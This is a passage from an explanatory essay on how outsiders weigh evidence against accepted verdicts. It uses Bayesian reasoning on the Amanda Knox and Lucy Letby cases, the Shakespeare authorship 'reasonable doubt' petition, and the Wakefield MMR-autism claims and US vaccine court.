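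The legal scholar Martha Grace Duncan doubts that people can read guilt in this way. Before turning to Knox, she studied seven children and adolescents charged with murder or attempted murder who seemed indifferent afterwards. In *What Not to Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered in Italy* (2017), she explains that she suspected some of them seemed indifferent because their feelings were too awful to bear. Seven chosen cases can't show how common this is, but they do suggest that strange behaviour after a death is a poor guide to character and an even poorer guide to who caused the death.

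### Did an hour on the internet beat the court?

The LessWrong readers mostly leaned towards the conclusion that Italy's highest court later reached, but one case is weak evidence that a method works. Many others also spent hours online and became sure that Knox was guilty, including the people who wrote the pro-guilt site. Courts disagreed too, with two convicting her and two acquitting her. The first acquittal followed a report by independent experts who criticised the DNA evidence, work that no reader of websites could have done.

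The survey had one advantage over a jury's verdict, because people had written down probabilities that others could check later. *Amanda Knox: post mortem* invited those who had given high estimates to explain what they now thought. One reader had at first called it "laughable" that a few minutes of research could overturn months of work by a jury, but he changed his mind within days of reading komponisto's post.

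### The case against Lucy Letby

Letby worked in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, where deaths and sudden collapses rose in 2015 and 2016. In August 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and of seven attempts to murder six others. It acquitted her of two further charges and could not agree on six more. In July 2024 a second jury convicted her of attempting to murder another baby.

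No one testified to seeing her harm a child, so the prosecution combined several kinds of evidence:

- Medical experts said that she had injected air into babies' veins or stomachs, overfed them with milk or injured them in other ways.
- Blood tests on two babies showed high insulin but little C-peptide, a substance the body releases along with its own insulin. The prosecution said that someone must have given them insulin.
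- A chart of 25 suspicious incidents showed that Letby was on duty for all of them, while no other nurse was.
- Police found confidential hospital papers at her home, and notes including the words "I am evil I did this". Other notes protested her innocence.

Komponisto's argument about Guede has no counterpart in the Letby case. Kercher had certainly been murdered, and the evidence identified a killer, whereas Letby's critics and defenders disagree about whether anyone murdered the babies. The experts in Sally Clark's case likewise disagreed about whether her babies had been murdered.

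### The staffing chart

The chart looks powerful because it seems very unlikely that an innocent nurse would be present every time. If she worked a third of all shifts and the incidents were unrelated, the chance of her being on duty for all 25 would be about 1 in 850 billion (one third to the power of 25). The prosecution did not give the jury such a figure, and reading it as the chance that she was innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

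Statisticians mainly object to how the incidents on the chart were selected. The chart left out other deaths and collapses on the unit, including some when Letby was not working. If investigators were more inclined to call an incident suspicious when she was there, their choices partly explain why she was present at all of them. In the extreme case, if they counted an incident only when she was on duty, the chart would look the same whether she was guilty or innocent, and its likelihood ratio would be 1.

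The prosecution's lead medical expert, Dewi Evans, has said he picked out suspicious incidents from the medical notes without knowing who was on duty. If all the incidents had been selected that way, the chart would be strong evidence that Letby's presence and the collapses were connected. Even then, the connection might exist because she worked more hours than her colleagues or looked after the sickest babies. Judging the chart requires a full record of which incidents investigators considered, who chose among them and what they knew when choosing.

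### The expert panel of February 2025

At Lucy Letby's trial, the prosecution's experts used a 1989 paper on air in the bloodstream of newborn babies. Shoo Lee, a Canadian neonatologist who had co-written the paper, thought they had misread it. He assembled 14 specialists from several countries to review the babies' medical records, and presented their conclusions in London on February 4, 2025. "We did not find any murders," he said. The panel attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care.

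The panel disputed the main medical claims. Lee said that the skin discolouration his paper described was not a sign of air injected into a vein, the method the prosecution alleged. The panel attributed one death to a blood clot. It also argued that the insulin test can give misleading results and that the readings were not abnormal for premature babies. Nobody had carried out the specialist follow-up test that could have confirmed the presence of manufactured insulin. At her trial, Letby had accepted that someone gave the two babies insulin but denied doing it herself.

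Lawyers for the babies' families replied that the panel's analysis was full of holes and largely repeated the defence case that the jury had already rejected. Evans stood by his conclusions. Prosecutors pointed out that two juries had convicted Letby and that appeal judges had refused her permission to appeal. In 2024, the judges had considered Lee's evidence about skin discolouration and held that it did not help Letby, because the prosecution's experts had not diagnosed injected air from the skin alone.

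A favourable report commissioned by the defence is weak evidence by itself, because lawyers can usually find a specialist who will support their side. Lee's panel of 14 experts deserves more weight, because its members worked without pay and he said they had agreed to publish whatever they found. However, they answered a medical question from records and did not have to weigh the notes, the papers at Letby's home or the witnesses' accounts. Nobody has cross-examined them in court about their findings.

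### How the question changes after a conviction

At a trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. After a conviction, the defendant loses the presumption of innocence and must give the Court of Appeal a reason to intervene. The court must allow an appeal if it thinks the conviction is unsafe. New evidence can make a conviction unsafe if it might reasonably have changed the jury's decision, as in Sally Clark's second appeal.

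An unsafe conviction may still be correct. Suppose the trial evidence made it 95% likely that a defendant was guilty, or odds of 19 to 1. New evidence that is four times as likely if she is innocent as if she is guilty would reduce the odds to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%. She is still probably guilty, but a jury that required 90% would have acquitted her. The court might then quash the conviction or order a new trial.

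The court also asks why the evidence was not presented at trial. Clark had a good answer, since a pathologist had kept the laboratory results to himself. Letby's position is harder because her lawyers had consulted medical experts before her first trial but called none of them. The only defence witnesses were Letby and a hospital plumber. The judges may admit late evidence when justice requires it, but they do not want defendants to hold back one set of experts and try another after losing.

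Someone who has lost an appeal can apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Commission cannot overturn a conviction itself, but it can send the case back to the Court of Appeal if it finds a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold the conviction. Judges have said this means more than an outside chance but can be less than an even one. Unless the Commission makes an exception, the possibility must come from evidence or an argument that the courts have not already considered.

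Discrepancies in a witness's evidence can be enough for the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) to refer a conviction to the Court of Appeal. In September 2026 it referred a man's murder conviction because evidence at his trial differed significantly from evidence at a later retrial, according to the CCRC's *Murder conviction referred to the Court of Appeal over discrepancies* (2026).

Critics say this test makes the Commission predict what the judges will do instead of deciding for itself whether something went wrong. If the Court of Appeal is too reluctant to admit mistakes, the Commission has to be reluctant too. But a referral that the court is bound to reject would give the applicant false hope and put the victims' families through another hearing.

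### Where the Letby case stands

Letby's lawyers applied to the Commission in February 2025, and it had not announced a decision by early December 2026. On July 17, 2026, it used its legal powers to direct London's Metropolitan Police to make inquiries into one aspect of the original investigation. The police opened a formal investigation on August 21. Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence in court. Such an inquiry gathers information for the Commission's review and does not mean the Commission has decided to refer the case.

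In November 2026 Letby's lawyers also asked for an urgent review because of reported clinical safety concerns involving Peter Hindmarsh, who had testified for the prosecution about insulin. They allege that the defence should have been told about these concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026). If they are right, the jury may have lacked a reason to question his judgement, though that would not by itself show he was wrong about the blood tests.

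The Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into how the hospital responded to the deaths, published its report on September 15, 2026. Its chair, the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, found a "complete failure at all levels" to protect the babies (CBS News, *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*, 2026). She concluded that some of the babies would have lived if managers had acted sooner (Stockwell, *Questions swirl over child killer Lucy Letby's case*, 2026).

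The inquiry accepted the convictions and did not retry them, so its report is not an independent finding that Letby is guilty. Adding it to the verdicts as further evidence of guilt would count the verdicts twice. If the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, the inquiry's criticism of how managers handled doctors' concerns might still stand, but its conclusion that stopping Letby would have saved lives would not.

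### What outsiders can do better than a jury

Outsiders can consider evidence that a jury never heard because a judge excluded it, the lawyers chose not to use it, or it did not exist yet. They can also ignore evidence more thoroughly than jurors can. Italy's highest court ruled that statements Knox had signed without a lawyer could not count against her on the murder charge. But the Perugia court tried the slander charge at the same time, so its jurors heard about them anyway.

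Outsiders also have more time than jurors and can ask more people. The Letby jury heard no medical expert for the defence, but anyone can now compare the views of the prosecution's experts with those of Lee's panel and the panel's critics. Outsiders can also wait for laboratory results, which jurors cannot do.

In Knox's case, outsiders could also examine the court's reasoning. Italian courts must publish their reasons, and the Perugia judges published their long report in March 2010, a few months after the LessWrong survey. English juries give no reasons, and the law forbids jurors to reveal their deliberations, so nobody outside the jury room knows how much the staffing chart mattered to Letby's jurors. A critic who discredits the chart therefore can't tell whether the verdict depended on it.

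### What outsiders do worse

Jurors see the witnesses, though this matters less than people tend to think. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments on lie detection and found that people could tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, little better than chance. The lack of cross-examination outside court matters more. A witness in court has to answer the other side's questions, but an expert at a press conference or someone who runs a website can avoid them.

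Jurors also have to hear both sides at length, while outsiders choose what to read and when to stop. Komponisto tried to correct for this by linking to one site arguing for Knox's guilt and one for her innocence, but many readers gave up on the one they found confusing. One said he had paid more attention to the innocence site because it was easier to follow, and kept his estimate of Knox's guilt higher to allow for that.

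People hear about a disputed conviction because someone has campaigned against it, and campaigners choose the facts that make the conviction look worst. The more shocking a conviction seems from a campaign's summary, the more important it is to find out what the summary left out.

Outsiders seldom face consequences for their mistakes. A LessWrong reader who was wrong about Knox didn't send anyone to prison or let a killer go free, and most readers used pseudonyms. A jury's mistake can do either, so jurors have a strong reason to be careful, although they too are anonymous and rarely learn whether they were right. Outsiders can still cause harm. Accusing a named doctor or nurse of causing a death can ruin a career, and bereaved parents have to live through each new theory about how their child died.

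One reader in the survey dealt with these problems by using his own record. He estimated that in about one in five cases where a similar story had convinced him a prisoner was innocent, he had changed his mind after learning more. The case for Knox's innocence also convinced him, so he put the probability of her guilt at 20%.

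## The Shakespeare authorship petition: a legal phrase in a historical argument

Nearly all literary scholars accept that William Shakespeare, an actor from Stratford-upon-Avon who died in 1616, wrote the plays and poems published under his name. Doubters have proposed more than fifty other authors. The leading candidate is Edward de Vere, 17th Earl of Oxford, whom the schoolmaster J. Thomas Looney proposed in 1920. De Vere's supporters call themselves Oxfordians. In 2007 a group of doubters issued a "Declaration of Reasonable Doubt About the Identity of William Shakespeare" and invited the public to sign it. Like those who dispute the Knox and Letby verdicts, they are outsiders challenging an accepted conclusion, but they applied a phrase from the criminal courts, "reasonable doubt", to a historical question.

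### What the signers declare

John Shahan, the Declaration's main author, chairs the Shakespeare Authorship Coalition, a California charity. The coalition accepts that there is a prima facie case for Shakespeare, meaning one that stands unless someone rebuts it. Shakespeare's name appears on title pages from his lifetime. In the First Folio, the 1623 collected edition of the plays, Ben Jonson calls the author "Sweet Swan of Avon" and Leonard Digges mentions his "Stratford moniment". Two actors from Shakespeare's company, John Heminges and Henry Condell, vouch for him in the same book, and the monument in Stratford's church seems to show a writer.

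The coalition then lists facts that it finds hard to reconcile with a writer's life. By its account, no play, poem or letter in Shakespeare's handwriting survives, only six shaky signatures. His will mentions no books. No record shows that he went to school or travelled abroad, yet the plays display wide knowledge of law, Italy and life at court. No surviving letter mentions his death. The signers declare that there is "room for reasonable doubt" about who the author was, and that universities should treat the question as legitimate.

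This is a modest claim. The signers even allow that reasonable people may differ about whether "a preponderance of the evidence" supports Shakespeare. Someone who thinks the criminal standard of proof is 90% probability, and that there is an 85% chance Shakespeare wrote the plays, could honestly sign.

The petition had 132 signers in April 2007, including the actors Derek Jacobi and Mark Rylance and 34 current or former university teachers (Shakespeare Authorship Coalition, 2007). By November 2009 it had more than 1,660, and two US Supreme Court justices, John Paul Stevens and the retired Sandra Day O'Connor, had just signed (Shakespeare Authorship Coalition, 2009). By December 2025 it had 5,664 signers, 958 of whom had taught at a college or university, but the coalition conceded that growth had slowed to 181 signers in a year (*Count Reaches 5,664, with 29 New Faculty, 5 New Notables*,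 2025).

### The moot court of 1987

Stevens had first judged the question two decades before he signed the petition. On September 25, 1987, he and two other Supreme Court justices, William Brennan and Harry Blackmun, heard two law professors debate it before about 1,000 people in a Washington church. Peter Jaszi argued for Oxford and James Boyle for Shakespeare. According to Frontline's *Three Recent Debates/Mock Trials on the Shakespeare Authorship Question*, Brennan, who presided, put the burden of proof on Oxford's side because it was challenging a long-established tradition.

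Brennan also set a high standard of proof. Wildenthal (2016), in *The Oxfordian Era on the Supreme Court*, cites the justices' published remarks to show that Brennan wanted "clear and convincing evidence" both that Shakespeare did not write the works and that Oxford did. Blackmun protested that Brennan had not cleared this with his colleagues. Shahan, in *Shahan Responds to Washington Post Attack on Justice Stevens*, says the standard was proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Shahan may be thinking of a joke by Stevens, who suggested that standard because its initials spell "bard".

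All three justices found that Oxford's side had not proved its case. According to The Advocate (2021), Brennan thought a good grammar school could have prepared Shakespeare to write the plays, which contain errors such as giving Bohemia a seacoast and having Cleopatra play billiards. But Blackmun called the ruling "the legal answer" and doubted that it was the correct one, and Stevens spoke of "gnawing doubts". The scholar who had helped Brennan prepare later wrote, in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Justice Shakespeare*, that all three had ruled Shakespeare the author. She mistook a ruling that Oxford's side had not proved its case for a ruling that Shakespeare wrote the plays, which is the same mistake as treating an acquittal as a finding of innocence.

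Oxfordians still resent the burden of proof. Stritmatter (2016), in *What's Past is Prologue*, thinks the court should first have asked whether anyone had proved the traditional case to the same standard. He quotes another Oxfordian, Ruth Loyd Miller, who said that a court trying Shakespeare for writing the works would find him "innocent as a lamb".

They are right that the burden can decide the result. Suppose Shakespeare is 70% likely to be the author, Oxford 10% and everyone else 20%. If clear and convincing evidence means at least 75%, whichever side bears the burden will lose, even though Shakespeare is seven times as likely as Oxford. That is a reason to drop the burden and compare the candidates. A mock jury in Boston did roughly that in 1993 and chose Shakespeare over Oxford by ten votes to four.

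Stevens and Blackmun later came to believe that Oxford was the author. Wildenthal says this "effectively reversed" the ruling by two votes to one, though they changed their minds after further study rather than another hearing. In April 2009 Stevens told the *Wall Street Journal* that the evidence against Shakespeare's authorship was "beyond a reasonable doubt", as ABA Journal's *Justice Stevens, a Shakespeare Buff, Says Real Author Was Nobleman* reported. This was a much stronger claim than the one in the Declaration he signed that November. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires a probability of 90%, the Declaration is correct as long as the probability that Shakespeare was the author is below 90%, while Stevens's statement requires that probability to be below 10%.

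### Doubt about one author and support for another

Anyone who rejects Shakespeare as the author must think that somebody else wrote the plays, whereas a jury can acquit a defendant without naming the real culprit. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made this point central to his reply to Stevens in Scientific American's *Skeptic's Take on the Life and Argued Works of Shakespeare*. He argued that historians, like scientists, should keep the leading explanation until a rival explains the known facts equally well and also explains some of the oddities.

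The usual reason for the criminal standard is that convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. That reason also doesn't apply here, because wrongly crediting Shakespeare with *Hamlet* is no worse than wrongly crediting Oxford. A historian who has to name an author should therefore name the most probable one.

Doubts about Shakespeare add little to the case for Oxford, as some invented figures show. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 98% chance that Shakespeare wrote the works, a 0.5% chance that Oxford did and a 1.5% chance that someone else did. She then learns of a gap in the records that is ten times as likely if Shakespeare was not the author. By Bayes' rule, Shakespeare falls to about 83% and Oxford rises to about 4%. She now has a reasonable doubt by the 90% standard, but Shakespeare is still almost twenty times as likely as Oxford to be the author.

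Shermer overstates his case in one respect, because evidence can refute a theory before anyone has a better one. Proof that Shakespeare could not write would rule him out even if nobody knew whom to credit instead, and historians would have to say that they didn't know. Shermer also ends his column by praising a book that he thinks proves Shakespeare's authorship "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard he had just called unsuitable for history.

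### "Room for doubt"

The coalition's answer to Shermer is that it isn't proposing a rival. In its Declaration, it names no other author and does not claim that Shakespeare definitely wasn't the author. It asks only that academics treat the question as legitimate.

Taken literally, this is a fair request. A question can deserve research even if one answer is 98% probable, since a new document could change the odds. Some scholars have also been needlessly rude. Stephen Greenblatt, a biographer of Shakespeare, compared the doubts to the belief that a film studio staged the moon landing, which doesn't address specific questions such as those about the will. But the subject is less taboo than the coalition suggests. When Jacobi launched the Declaration in Britain, he was to present it to the convenor of a master's course in authorship studies at Brunel University, according to Times Higher Education.

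The Shakespeare Authorship Coalition has not kept to its modest claim, either. In 2016 it announced in *Clarifications and changes to the Declaration of Reasonable Doubt* that it was now "virtually certain" that the Stratford man was not the author. Shahan is an Oxfordian. The coalition has also helped fund a campaign aimed at high-school literature teachers. The campaign's organisers wrote in the Shakespeare Oxford Fellowship's *Shakespeare Oxford Newsletter* (2025) that they hope to "foster the next generation of Oxfordians". Critics who say that doubts about Shakespeare serve as a route to Oxford therefore have good evidence, though it concerns the organisers and not everyone who signed.

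Shahan also emphasizes that the Shakespeare Birthplace Trust, which runs the Stratford museums, declined the coalition's offer of £40,000 to prove Shakespeare's authorship in a mock trial. Shahan thinks the refusal makes no sense if the Trust could win. But it is weak evidence, because a body sure of its case might also refuse so as not to give its opponents publicity.

### Missing letters and books

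In 2009, Stevens asked, "Where are the books?" He also asked why Shakespeare had left no letters. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that no literary papers would survive if Shakespeare was a writer, compared with if he was not. Their absence is almost certain if he was not a writer. If he was, its probability depends on how often no such papers survive from other playwrights of the period.

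Shermer points out that no manuscripts, receipts, diaries or letters survive for Christopher Marlowe either, though he was one of the most successful playwrights of the time. One playwright isn't enough to establish how often such records survive, but the table shows what various rates would imply for a reader who starts out 98% confident that Shakespeare wrote the plays.

| Share of playwrights who left no such papers | Likelihood ratio against Shakespeare | Probability that he was the author |
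|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 33% |

Shahan concedes that very few manuscripts of plays or poems survive from the period, so the missing play manuscripts belong near the top of the table. He says letters survive for most of the other major writers, so the missing letters may belong lower down.

The absence of books from Shakespeare's will is weaker evidence against his authorship. Boyle (1987), in *Brief of Appellee William Shakespeare (or Shakspere) of Stratford-upon-Avon*, attributes this omission partly to the standard form of Elizabethan wills. Shakespeare had no plays to leave, since he had sold them to the theatre. The surviving documents are mostly legal records, as Boyle thinks one would expect.

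The coalition's boldest claim is that Shakespeare is the only supposed writer of his time with no evidence of a literary career from his own lifetime. The claim relies on a comparison by the researcher Diana Price, and comparing him with other writers is the right approach. But many people mentioned Shakespeare the writer while he was alive. The coalition sets these mentions aside because none of these people identified him as the man from Stratford, though it admits that the mentions would be evidence of a career if they referred to the Stratford man. The comparison is fair only if the coalition is equally strict about what counts as a reference to Marlowe or Jonson.

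The gaps are not independent either. The coalition believes that Shakespeare's daughters could barely write. If the daughters threw out his papers, the letters and any drafts would have disappeared together. Counting each gap as separate evidence against him repeats Meadow's mistake with the two cot deaths.

### What Oxford's authorship would require

Oxford died in 1604, and scholars date several of the plays later. *The Tempest* is the usual example, because most scholars think Shakespeare drew on accounts of a shipwreck off Bermuda in 1609. Stevens objected that some of the dates rest on the assumption that Shakespeare was the author. His objection is reasonable for dates fitted to the outline of Shakespeare's life, but not for a play that uses an event from after Oxford's death. Oxfordians have to redate such plays or find another explanation for the later material.

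Oxfordians also have to explain why Oxford hid his authorship. They usually answer that writing for the stage would have disgraced a nobleman, but Boyle notes that Oxford was already known as a poet and playwright. The critic Francis Meres listed him among the best writers of comedy, and named Shakespeare separately in the same list. If Shakespeare was as close to illiterate as some Oxfordians think, he was also a strange choice as a front man.

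If Oxford wrote the plays, other people must have known. Stevens himself told the Oxfordians that they were describing a conspiracy, which he thought must have begun with an order from the monarch or her chief minister, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SHAKSPERE SHAKEN BY MOOT COURT*. So few papers survive from the period that the lack of any record of the secret would not be very surprising. But Jonson, Digges, Heminges and Condell all named Shakespeare of Stratford as the author in print, nearly two decades after Oxford's death, so if the theory is right, each of them lied or was fooled. Shahan accepts this and thinks that the Folio and the Stratford monument were part of a deception.

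The positive case for Oxford consists mostly of parallels. Polonius in *Hamlet* resembles Lord Burghley, Oxford's guardian, whose daughter Oxford married. The ABA Journal's summary wrongly has Hamlet marrying Polonius's daughter. Oxfordians also find echoes of the plays in Oxford's poems and letters, and in verses marked in his Bible. These parallels would be strong evidence if a similar search through the life of another well-read courtier found far fewer. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many to expect by chance in some thirty-seven plays. Boyle adds that Oxfordians have used the same methods to credit Oxford with works by Marlowe, John Lyly and others, which suggests that the methods would link him to almost any work.

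A lack of evidence also counts against Oxford. The Shakespeare editor Gary Taylor pointed out in a 1992 debate, summarised by Frontline, that some of Oxford's letters survive but no document identifies him as the author of the plays.

### The evidence for Shakespeare

The best evidence that the Stratford man wrote the plays is a chain of documents linking him to the actor and the writer. His will leaves small bequests to three fellow actors, Heminges, Condell and Richard Burbage, and the coalition accepts that he acted and invested in the theatre. Heminges and Condell later presented him as the author in the Folio. The coalition replies that the bequests were an afterthought, added between the lines, and that parts of the Folio sound like a sales pitch. Even if the Folio exaggerated its praise to sell books, that would hardly explain why it named the wrong author.

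The coalition also complains that the Folio appeared seven years after Shakespeare's death. The delay matters less because the witnesses had known him. Historians accept a good deal about Alexander the Great from Plutarch, who wrote some four centuries after Alexander's death.

*Greene's Groatsworth of Wit*, a 1592 pamphlet published under the name of the playwright Robert Greene, connects the actor with writing during his lifetime. It attacks an "upstart Crow" with a "Tyger's hart wrapt in a Player's hide" who thinks he can write verse as well as anyone, and calls him "Shake-scene". The second phrase parodies a line from *Henry VI*. Boyle reads the passage as an attack on an actor who had begun to write plays, and it is hard to read it any other way. He also cites a record of a performance by Shakespeare's company that names "Shaxberd" as the playwright.

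Boyle thinks part of the manuscript of the play *Sir Thomas More* is almost certainly in Shakespeare's handwriting. If so, it would refute the claim that none of his literary writing survives. The manuscript is weaker evidence than the other documents, because experts can compare the handwriting only with the six signatures.

The plays also fit Shakespeare's schooling. Shermer notes that they often refer to schoolmasters and schoolbooks but seldom to university life. Their author could have been a grammar-school boy, as Jonson was.

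Computer studies of style can show that the same person wrote two texts, but not where that person was born. In October 2026, Múlt-kor's *Számítógépes elemzés bizonyítja Shakespeare és Marlowe közös drámaírását* (2026) reported that researchers at the universities of Kent and Leeds had compared the anonymous play *Edward III* with the known work of ten playwrights and found that Shakespeare and Marlowe wrote it together. An Oxfordian can reply that "Shakespeare's" style is Oxford's. But that reply makes the Oxfordian theory less plausible, because it means that an earl who was hiding his authorship wrote plays with Marlowe, a shoemaker's son.

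No play survives under Oxford's name, so testing him directly means comparing the plays with his poems and letters. Some scholars say stylistic tests have already ruled him out. Shahan has co-written articles disputing this, according to the Shakespeare Oxford Fellowship's *Read and Sign the Declaration of Reasonable Doubt*. The documentary evidence for Shakespeare is firmer than the stylistic evidence.

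### Why the doubts attract people

The signers' comments suggest that the oddities win people over. In the Shakespeare Authorship Coalition's *List of academic signatories by field*, one signer cites "the lack of writings found in Shakspere's hand" and another cites the absence of manuscripts of unfinished work. These few comments come from people who chose to explain themselves, so they can't show how common the motive is.

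A long list may also persuade because each item needs its own answer. Shahan estimates that the Declaration takes twenty minutes to read, and his separate list of twenty-one reasons for doubt takes less time. The lawyers' briefs in 1987 ran to more than 100 pages each. A reader who hears good answers to five of the reasons may feel that sixteen remain, although some of those may describe the same gap. This explanation is plausible, but the signers' comments don't test it.

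There is better evidence that famous supporters help. The coalition had 282 signers when Jacobi and Rylance launched the Declaration in Britain, five months after it first appeared. It gained nearly 800 more in the next two weeks. Press coverage presumably attracted many of them, but the press covered the launch because of the actors.

The coalition denies arguing from authority and says it lists eminent doubters only to show that doubters aren't cranks. The list is a fair answer to that insult. But the Declaration also says there is "reasonable doubt, expressed by very credible people", which uses the doubters' standing as proof that their doubt is reasonable. Mark Twain and Justice Stevens add little to the evidence if they were persuaded by the same gaps in the records. The petition also gives people who looked into the question and were satisfied with Shakespeare no way to record that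 view, so its total can't show what share of informed people have doubts.

Legal eminence is a poor guide to the authorship question. In April 1916 a Chicago judge named Tuthill ruled that Francis Bacon had written Shakespeare's works, but he withdrew the ruling within two weeks. According to The Advocate, when a visitor to his chambers recited a speech from Edward Bulwer-Lytton's 1839 play *Richelieu*, the judge said that only a scholar as profound as Bacon could have written it.

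Critics often attribute the doubts to snobbery about a glove-maker's son, and Justice Antonin Scalia's wife teased him along those lines for supporting Oxford. But nobody can tell from a list of signatures whether the signers had that motive. A more sympathetic explanation is that doubters may enjoy looking for clues, though this too rests on anecdotes. According to an article from the Shakespeare Oxford Fellowship, Stevens thought one scene with Polonius was especially relevant to the authorship question because of its "total irrelevance to the plot". Readers who treat the plays as a puzzle can find a clue even in a scene that seems to have no purpose.

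## Vaccines and autism: from twelve children to a national policy dispute

The MMR vaccine protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* that linked the vaccine to autism, a developmental condition that affects communication and behaviour. The journal later retracted the paper, and large studies have found no link. American families brought about 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its website to state that studies "have not ruled out" a link. The wording resembles the Shakespeare doubters' "room for reasonable doubt", but a mistake about vaccines can lead to deaths.

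### Wakefield's twelve children

Wakefield's paper described twelve children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms, eight of whom had autism. He suggested that the MMR vaccine had inflamed their intestines, letting harmful proteins leak into the blood and reach the brain.

Even if Wakefield had reported everything honestly, the paper would have shown only that some children have both autism and bowel trouble, and that some of them developed signs of autism soon after vaccination. It could not have shown that the vaccine was the cause, because he had no comparison group of unvaccinated children.

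An invented example shows how little such a series proves. Suppose a country vaccinates 600,000 children a year, and 1 in 200 of them, or 3,000, are autistic. Their parents first notice something wrong at some point in a twelve-month period that includes the vaccination, with every week equally likely. About 115 families will notice it in the two weeks after the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect on autism. A clinic known for its interest in such cases could easily find twelve. It could find them whether or not the vaccine causes autism, so the twelve cases have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

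A few cases can be strong evidence when the condition is otherwise almost unknown, as with the limb defects that the drug thalidomide caused around 1960. Autism was never that rare, and an honest version of the paper would have justified a bigger study.

According to the review *Vaccine Safety*, the *Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper because it misrepresented clinical and biological data, and this contributed to his removal from the UK medical register. The timing also contradicted his theory that the bowel disease came first, because the children's bowel symptoms had started after their autism.

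According to another review, *Vaccine Myth-Buster*, Wakefield had also taken money from a lawyer's office connected to the children in the study. This matters for the evidence as well as for his character. If families reach a study because somebody already suspects the vaccine, nearly all their children will have fallen ill soon after vaccination, even if the vaccine didn't cause the illness. Ten of his twelve co-authors withdrew the interpretation that MMR was to blame, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. The retraction removes the paper as evidence against the vaccine but doesn't show that the vaccine is safe.

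### Why the timing convinces parents

Doctors give the first MMR injection at about the age when parents begin to notice signs of autism, and the coincidence can overwhelm a family. Michelle Cedillo's parents brought one of the main court cases, *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, and the first ruling on her claim (Hastings, 2009) includes her medical records.

At her first birthday Michelle could say several words. On December 20, 1995, aged 15 months, she seemed well and had her MMR injection. A week later she had a fever and a rash. The fever came back in January and reached 105.7°F (about 41°C). In March her paediatrician wrote that she was "talking less since ill in Jan." By July 1997 she had a diagnosis of severe autism. A neurologist who saw her that year thought the fevers had probably done some harm, but found it "very difficult to say" whether the vaccination was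 responsible.

Her parents had some reason to suspect the vaccine. Suppose the signs of autism have an 80% chance of appearing within a month of the injection if MMR caused the autism, and a 1 in 12 chance otherwise. The timing then has a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. But if the prior probability that MMR caused this child's autism was 1 in 1,000, the timing raises it only to about 1%. Parents see the sequence of events in their own child, but they don't see the children who had the same injection and stayed well, or those who lost their words the month before it was due.

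Parents can also misremember the order of events. A parent who has come to suspect the injection may date everything else by it. Hastings noted that Michelle's mother's account mostly agreed with the medical records but differed on a few points relevant to when the autism and the bowel symptoms began.

The review *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* summarises a 2001 study in which Fombonne and Chakrabarti tested the timing by comparing groups of autistic children from before and after the introduction of MMR. If the vaccine made children lose skills they already had, such losses should have been more common in the later group. The rate was 18.4% in the earlier group and 15.6% in the later one, a difference that could easily be chance. They also measured the time from the injection to the parents' first concern. The average was 248 days in children who had lost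 skills and 272 days in those who had not. That difference was also within what chance would explain, and both delays are long for an effect that parents usually describe as sudden.

The same review lists a Finnish-led study by Peltola and colleagues (1998), which followed 31 children who had digestive symptoms after vaccination, from about 3 million doses given. None had developed autism after an average of more than nine years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 1 child in 200 becomes autistic anyway, a group of 31 would usually include no cases. But it does count against the idea that a bad bowel reaction to the vaccine usually leads to autism.

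### The claims in the vaccine court

Congress set up a compensation programme in 1986 for people injured by vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that families must generally apply to it before suing a manufacturer, and that applicants don't have to prove anyone was at fault. Judges called special masters decide the claims, and government lawyers defend them.

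By July 2002, so many families had sought compensation for autism that the special masters of the US Court of Federal Claims created the Omnibus Autism Proceeding to handle the court's backlog of about 5,000 cases. The families' lawyers proposed trying a few test cases first. Three of them, brought for Michelle Cedillo, Yates Hazlehurst and Colten Snyder, tested the theory that MMR causes autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some other childhood vaccines.

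The standard of proof was a preponderance of the evidence, as is usual in civil cases. When certain injuries appear soon after certain vaccines, the law presumes that the vaccine caused them. The Cedillos' claim did not involve such an injury, so they had to prove causation. In an earlier case, *Althen*, an appeal court had set out what that required: a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between vaccination and injury.

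This test is generous to claimants. They need no published research if a medical expert supports their theory, and they can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a treating doctor's notes. Close cases are decided in favor of the injured person. Once claimants have made a case on all three points, the government must prove that something else caused the injury.

The timing of Michelle's fever and lost speech gave her parents a good argument, but their theory of the cause depended on several steps. The theory was that thimerosal had damaged her immune system, that she therefore could not clear the weakened measles virus in the MMR vaccine, and that the virus had settled in her intestines and then inflamed her brain. A theory that needs every step to be true is less likely than any one of its steps. If each of three steps is 70% likely given the steps before it, all three together are about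 34% likely.

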